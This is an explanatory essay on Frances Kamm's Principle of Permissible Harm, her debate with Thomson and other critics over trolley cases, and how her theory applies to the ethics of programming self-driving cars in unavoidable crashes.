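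She tentatively proposes that killing the one person can be permissible only if it prevents something that others have a complaint against. The one person has a complaint against being hit in both cases. In the Bystander Case, the five do too, because the trolley will take lives that they would otherwise have gone on living without the bystander's help. The five on the machine depend on aid that its owner may withdraw, so they have no complaint if he uses a trolley to withdraw it.

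Kamm accepts that this makes the PPH too broad as she stated it, because not every greater good can justify the harm. She also accepts that this means it can sometimes matter who turns the trolley, since the owner of the machine is allowed to end his own aid.

The solution depends heavily on an unexplained notion of complaint. Kamm wants the bystander to be permitted to act even if a strong wind is blowing the trolley toward the five, so she has to say that the five can have a complaint without having one against anybody. She suggests that their complaint is that they are not receiving "rightful treatment". Without an independent account of rightful treatment, this comes close to repeating the verdicts that needed reconciling.

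### Relations between the victims

Kamm begins her positive argument by separating the agent's relation to the people he affects from the victims' relation to one another. The driver and the bystander differ in the first, since the driver will kill the five if he does nothing, while the bystander will only let them die. The relation among the victims is the same whoever turns the trolley. One person dies because it moved away from five others, whom it would otherwise have killed.

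Kamm imagines a driver with three choices. He can run into five people on the track ahead. He can turn the trolley onto a track across a bridge, where it will knock two people to their deaths. Or he can press a switch that drops one man in front of the trolley, stopping it. If only the number of people he kills mattered, he should drop the man. Kamm suggests that it could be permissible to kill the two but not the one, because the two would die as a result of turning the trolley away from the five, while the driver would be using the one man to stop it.

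Kamm then challenges Thomson. If it is wrong for a bystander to make the workman die in place of the five merely to avoid letting them die, it is not clear why it should be right for a driver to do so to avoid killing them. In both cases the workman loses his life and the five are saved.

Thomson would answer that the driver has a stronger reason to act, because he would otherwise commit a terrible injustice. Kamm agrees that the driver has a stronger personal reason, but denies that this gives him a wider permission. If someone urgently needs to reach a hospital, I may take your car without asking, because his need overrides your right to it. This holds whether I have a duty to drive him there or am simply being kind.

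On this view the duty not to kill can still be stricter than the duty to save. The driver might be required to turn the trolley and make great sacrifices to avoid killing the five, while the bystander is permitted to turn it or leave it alone. Kamm argues that a duty can be stricter in this sense without always taking precedence. Someone might have to spend more to keep a business contract than to rescue a drowning stranger, but still be permitted to break the contract to rescue the stranger. Kamm is less sure than Thomson that the driver must act. She doubts that letting the trolley run on would in itself be unjust to the five if he did so because he could not bring himself to kill someone deliberately.

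Kamm also found a likely exception to her claim that drivers have no special permission. Suppose a driver has brought a trolley to a crossroads, where it will kill many people if it stays. He can turn it toward Jim or toward Joe, and he may toss a coin to decide which. But if the trolley is already heading for Joe, a bystander should not toss a coin to decide whether to send it toward Jim. Kamm therefore limits her claim to cases in which the agent would otherwise kill more people.

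Personal ties also matter. Kamm thinks a person in the path of a trolley may push it away even if it will then kill five others, but may not save himself with a bomb that kills five. A friend or bodyguard might also be allowed to turn the trolley away from him and toward the five. Kamm grants that this may seem shocking but thinks it need not, because people may sometimes favour those they care about. A bystander with no such tie should be impartial and pursue the greater good by permissible means.

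The workman may resist by sending the trolley back, even if it then kills the five or the person who turned it toward him. Kamm suggests this may be partly because the five would be no worse off than if nobody had acted. It may also be because whoever turned the trolley infringed the workman's rights, even if justifiably. This view keeps the most convincing part of Thomson's argument from consent, that the workman has no duty to accept his death. It also means that two people at two switches could send a trolley back and forth without either acting wrongly.

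### Why so many people would turn the trolley

Thomson needed to explain why most people get the Bystander Case wrong, if they do. She suggested that the more drastic an assault a killing involves, the more abhorrent it seems. Pushing a man off a bridge is a drastic assault, whereas the bystander saves the five by "merely turning a trolley".

Kamm answers that the bystander in the Two-Trolleys Case also merely turns a trolley, and she doubts that people would find this permissible. She also imagines turning a second trolley up onto the bridge so that it knocks the man into the path of the first, and doubts that this would make anyone more willing to topple him. These examples count against Thomson's explanation if people judge them as Kamm predicts, but she offers no survey showing that they do.

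### The commentators and the state of the dispute

In *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, Thomson shifted to criticizing Kamm's method. According to Azadegan's 2016 review of the book, she said that explaining which killings are permissible requires a moral theory, and that dozens of invented cases can't replace one. She also argued that if the bystander may turn the trolley in the ordinary case, he may turn it in the Loop Case too, because he may be unable to tell whether the side track loops back. Kamm already thinks that turning the trolley in the Loop Case can be permissible, so this objection counts only against people who think it is wrong.

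Hurka and Kagan criticised the PPH itself. Azadegan reports that Hurka considered a justified raid on a munitions factory that will kill civilians nearby. The PPH seems to forbid the raid if bomb fragments will kill them, but to allow it if the factory's explosion will. Hurka found this very hard to accept, since both are steps in a single sequence of means. Kagan said he did not find it at all obvious why it should matter morally whether a death results from saving the many or from a mere means to saving them. Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem Mysteries on Trial*, responds to all three commentators and takes up Kagan's demand for theories that justify our judgements about cases. The obvious answer to Kagan is her suggestion that the permissible killings substitute one person for others, while the wrong ones subordinate him. Azadegan objects that it is still unclear why the causal difference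 should amount to subordination.

Philosophers still disagree. Mahon sides with Thomson and argues that Kant's moral theory also forbids the bystander to throw the switch. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, calls her final view illuminating but mistaken. William FitzPatrick, in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), also argues that the bystander may throw the switch, but he bases this on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public places.

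Kamm's criticisms of the Self-Cost Claim and of the principle about killing five are convincing, and together they remove most of Thomson's support for treating the bystander differently from the driver. But they do not show that the bystander may turn the trolley. That conclusion still depends on the judgement that Thomson gave up, or on a reason why the victims' relations to one another should determine whether turning it is permissible.

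## What does the theory say about self-driving cars?

Kamm considered programmed vehicles as early as *Morality, Mortality* (1996), where she imagined a self-driving ambulance carrying dying patients. As *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts, someone must program the ambulance in advance either always to put speed first, even if it will run into pedestrians, or never to do so. Kamm asked whether anyone could justify putting speed first.

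Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) counts against running over a pedestrian to get patients to hospital. The drive is a mere means to the patients' recovery, and it would kill the pedestrian directly. Kamm already forbids driving five dying people over loose rocks that would fall on a bystander, and it would be odd to forbid that but permit running him over.

One argument for the faster setting has no counterpart in the usual trolley cases, because the programmer chooses before anyone knows who will be a patient and who will be in the road. If speed saves five patients for each pedestrian it kills, it may improve everyone's chance of survival, and the whole town might vote for it. But the town might also vote for the transplant doctor for the same reason. The PPH classifies a killing by how it comes about and has no clause about votes or chances.

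Kamm turned to real self-driving cars in *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020), a chapter in a collection that Liao edited. By then, Nyholm reports, she saw important differences between what had interested her in the ambulance and the ethics of actual self-driving cars. She returned to the subject in *Rights and Their Limits*. CPLB, the Rutgers bioethics centre on whose advisory board she sits, announced the book in *Frances Kamm releases a new book, Rights and Their Limits* (2022). The notice mentions chapters on "possible implications" of the trolley problem for programming cars, medical treatment and redistributive economic policy. The book's abstract is equally tentative, saying that Kamm considers the "possibility" that the trolley problem can help determine what rights are involved in programming cars.

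### What the comparison gets wrong

The best-known car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that psychologists and behavioural economists ran at MIT. Participants saw cartoons of unavoidable crashes and chose what the car should do, for example whether it should kill three grandfathers or four toddlers. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories.

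According to Nyholm, Kamm objects that many dilemmas of this kind do not raise the trolley problem. Philosophers built the trolley cases to compare different ways of killing one person to save several. The choice between grandfathers and toddlers varies the ages and numbers of the victims, but the car would kill either group in the same way. People's answers may be interesting, but they cannot test the PPH. We also cannot use the PPH to decide whether a car should favour the young.

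Her other complaint concerns liability. People are liable to a harm if they have acted in a way that makes it fitting for them to bear it. In a standard trolley case, nobody is more to blame than anyone else for being in danger, but Kamm thinks we cannot assume this about a real crash. A pedestrian may have run out against a red light, or a driver may have been speeding. Nyholm finds virtually the same point in the work of the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. If one person's recklessness caused the danger, it can seem fitting for that person to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution.

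Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) covers harm to innocent people who threaten nobody, so it does not account for who caused the emergency. This is a serious limit. Suppose five people cause an emergency by running into the road while one person waits on the pavement. The PPH allows the car to steer away from the five even if this kills the one, but doing so could still wrong him, because the five should bear a risk they created. The PPH provides no way to decide how many reckless people outweigh one careful person.

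Kauppinen also holds users of self-driving cars responsible for the risks they bring to the road, and would program the cars to shift risk from outsiders to users. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, agrees that responsibility for risk matters but suspects that it sometimes matters indirectly. If a car kills a bystander, we may count its user as having done the harm partly because the user was responsible for the risk.

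### The dying passenger

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard adapts a case that Kamm discussed. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for it to swerve, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The passenger will die of his injuries if the car stops, but the car will kill the pedestrian if it drives on. Woollard thinks the car must stop, just as a human trolley driver would have to, and that the best explanation is that driving on would be doing harm, whereas stopping would only allow it.

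One person dies either way, so a rule to minimise deaths would not determine what the car should do. If the car had five dying passengers, the same rule would require it to drive on. The PPH would still forbid this, for the same reason it forbids the speeding ambulance.

### Five people ahead and one to the side

For a fuller comparison, imagine an empty car whose brakes have failed. Five people are in the road ahead and one is at the side. All six are innocent, and every outcome is certain. The verdicts below come from applying the PPH as Kamm states it in her Tanner Lectures, not from her chapter on cars.

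In the simplest design, the car steers away from five people and toward one, whom it kills. This matches the Driver Case, except that the car does not run on rails. The car's moving away from the five constitutes their being free of the threat, and the same movement kills the one, so the Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) permits the turn.

Suppose instead that the car can't turn far enough to miss the five, but it can hit the person at the roadside with its wing and knock him into the road in front of the car, where his body will stop it. The PPH forbids this for the same reason it forbids toppling a man from a bridge. Knocking him over is a mere means, and it leads to a harm that is itself a mere means of stopping the car.

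In a third design, a control system sends another empty car to push the runaway off course, and this second car runs over the one person on the way. His death is a side effect that does nothing to help the five, as it was when the runaway steered toward him, so a defender of the Doctrine of Double Effect would have trouble distinguishing the two cases. Under the PPH, they differ because sending the second car is a mere means to the five's safety and kills him directly, which makes it wrong, as in Kamm's Two-Trolleys Case.

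Each design kills one person and saves five. A car that only counted deaths would treat them as equally good, so engineers who accepted the PPH would have to give the software information about how each manoeuvre would cause the rescue and the death. The verdict on the second car is the hardest to accept. Many readers will see little difference between a car that swerves into someone and a car that hits him on its way to help, and will ask why the difference should matter to the victim. Kamm answers that we subordinate him to a device, but this answer is the least secure part of her theory.

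The same distinction applies to cars with passengers. Suppose the runaway car has one person inside and can avoid the five only by turning into a wall. The PPH permits the turn, since the car's moving away is again what makes the five safe. But if a skidding lorry threatens the five, and a car with one passenger could save them by driving into the lorry's path, the PPH forbids it, because the collision would be a mere means that kills the passenger directly.

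Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use a case of this second kind in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. In their Microcar Case, as Hölzer describes it, an empty car with failed brakes is approaching five pedestrians at a red light. The only way to save them is to send a small self-driving car into the empty car's path, killing the passenger inside. Paulo and Kirchmair compare this to pushing a man off a bridge. The comparison is slightly loose, because the small car could stop the empty one even if the passenger's body contributed nothing. Woollard's version of the bridge case, in which the person is inside a heavy metal sphere, fits better. Under the PPH, sending the small car is impermissible whether or not the passenger's body helps.

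Woollard also warns against saying that such a car would demand too much of its passengers. They do nothing during the crash and are simply moved by the car. They are therefore protected by a constraint against others harming them, not by a permission to refuse a sacrifice. Kamm makes a similar distinction against Thomson, between imposing a loss on someone and demanding that he volunteer for it.

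### Driver, bystander or programmer

On Thomson's final view, what a runaway car should do depends on who the agent is. If the programmer is like a driver, the car must steer toward the one person, but if the programmer is like a bystander, it must not. Neither comparison fits well. Perhaps the closest match is Kamm's Bystanding Driver, who is thrown from the trolley he started and lands beside a switch. Similarly, a company that puts a car on the road has started something that may kill five people, though nobody from the company is at the wheel.

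Unlike anyone in the trolley cases, the programmer acts long before the emergency. Woollard points out that programmers already have to prepare the car for such situations, and that programming it to act need not involve more agency than programming it not to. It is therefore hard to describe an instruction to carry on as merely letting the five die.

The comparison matters less for Kamm, because the PPH permits both the driver and the bystander to turn the trolley. But the agent's position can still affect whether turning is required. A human bystander is allowed to do nothing partly because his body and his efforts are his own. Woollard argues that an empty car has no such claim to its body. If saving more people is permissible, widely accepted and technically manageable, and carries no risk of legal liability, society could make it a condition of allowing the car on the road. Combined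 with Kamm's view that turning the trolley is permissible, this suggests that an empty car might be required to make a turn that a bystander could decline to make.

Woollard develops this argument from a case by the philosopher Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a self-driving car can either brake and let the crash happen or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that, with no passengers aboard, it is unclear who the demand would fall on, but leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. The PPH does not settle that either, because it covers only people who threaten nobody, and the motorcyclist, though he may be entirely innocent, is part of what threatens the crowd.

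In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. Car makers might prefer to think of themselves as the passenger's bodyguard, but Kamm's view of bodyguards gives them little help. She does allow that a bodyguard might turn a trolley away from the person he protects and toward five others. In her example, however, the trolley is coming at that person from outside, whereas a car that runs down five pedestrians to spare its passenger is itself the threat.

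### Can a machine do harm?

All of this assumes that moral limits on killing apply to what a car does. Woollard discusses a paper by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who think that self-driving cars are closer to natural disasters than to people, because the cars lack the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. If they are right, perhaps a car can't violate a constraint against doing harm, just as lightning doesn't infringe our rights when it strikes us.

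Woollard answers that people can do harm through objects, even by staying still. If a car skids toward a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, the driver still does harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. Warren Quinn gave an example closer to the ambulance. A rescuer is on a train to save five people, sees a man on the track, and deliberately does not stop the train. Quinn thought this counted as harming the man, because the rescuer controls the train and intends it to go on. Woollard doubts that control and intention are enough. Someone who lets a log roll into his enemy, when he could easily have blocked it, may act very badly, but he seems only to allow the harm.

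We have no settled practice for deciding who, if anyone, counts as doing what a self-driving car does. Woollard thinks we may have to create one, either by identifying some person with the car or by treating the car as if it were an agent. Woollard rejects exempting cars from constraints altogether, because nobody should be happy with a car that is under no constraint against running over pedestrians.

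Kamm's theory withstands this objection fairly well. The PPH is mostly about how the deaths and rescues of the people in the road are related, which does not depend on who or what is steering. The Doctrine of Triple Effect is harder to apply to self-driving cars because it depends on what the agent intends. If a car has no intentions, we have to consider the programmer's instead, and the programmer may never have imagined the manoeuvre.

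### Risk, responsibility and idealised cases

Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases leave out what matters most in programming cars. In a trolley case we know for certain who will die, whereas a programmer has to work with probabilities and injuries of unknown severity. Discussions of trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm recalls that when students ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man, philosophy teachers usually tell them to ignore the question. People can't ignore questions of responsibility after a real crash. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and Tesla denied all responsibility when a driver using its Autopilot died later that year. After an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber offered her family a financial settlement.

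Other critics doubt that the dilemmas will arise. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that if a car is working normally and someone is already within its braking distance, it is always safest to brake hard rather than swerve.

Keeling replies that these cases are idealisations. The ideal gas law does not describe every real gas, but it is useful in physics, and an unlikely crash can help us work out which values should guide a car's design. This answers Himmelreich and Davnall, because a case can test a principle even if it never happens. The reply works less well against the objection about risk. Every ambulance journey is a mere means with some small chance of killing a pedestrian directly. If we treated that chance like a certain death, the PPH would forbid ambulances. Anyone applying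 the PPH to traffic needs a further rule about which risks are small enough to impose, and they cannot get one from idealised cases with fixed outcomes.

The objection about responsibility is easier to answer. Whether a manoeuvre was permissible is a separate question from who should pay for its results. Kamm thinks that someone who justifiably turns a trolley may still infringe the victim's rights, so she can accept that a company owes compensation for a crash even if the car's manoeuvre was permissible.

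### Should cars swerve?

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments, much as Kamm does, and argues that the trolley problem is about explaining judgements that seem to conflict, not about what to do in any single case. One such problem would be to justify the claim that automated vehicles should not swerve, even if we accept that we should divert a trolley in an apparently similar case.

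The PPH does not explain this difference. A car that steers away from five people saves and kills in the same way as a turned trolley, so anyone who thinks cars should stay on course needs another reason. One possible reason is that a person on the pavement has not accepted the dangers of the road. In her first Tanner Lecture, Kamm raises a similar question about sending a trolley off its track and down a slope toward someone far from any rails. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm summarises, argue that the early trolley literature can help distinguish people who are "involved" in a traffic emergency from those who are not, a distinction that is not part of the PPH as Kamm states it.

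Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action, for the more practical reason that current systems cannot always determine how many people are in front of them, let alone their ages. Hölzer also thinks philosophers have failed to explain why redirecting a threat is permissible, and mentions that Thomson gave up the judgement that it is. But Thomson gave it up only for bystanders, so her change of mind supports Hölzer only if a car's programmer is more like a bystander than the trolley's driver. Hölzer cites Kamm's 2020 chapter only once, in a footnote, as an example of disagreement with Paulo and Kirchmair's description of trolley cases as "philosophical gold".

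Some evidence also suggests that people judge cars and trolleys differently. In one survey that Hölzer cites, about 90 per cent of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley. In another study, about self-driving cars, people could choose equal treatment, meaning that the car would favour neither group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives, but Hölzer, who checked the supplementary data, thinks they reversed the figures and that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment. Even if Hölzer is right, the two surveys don't contradict each other, because the first measured what people think is permissible and the second measured what they prefer. Someone can believe that a car may steer toward one person to save five without wanting cars to do it.
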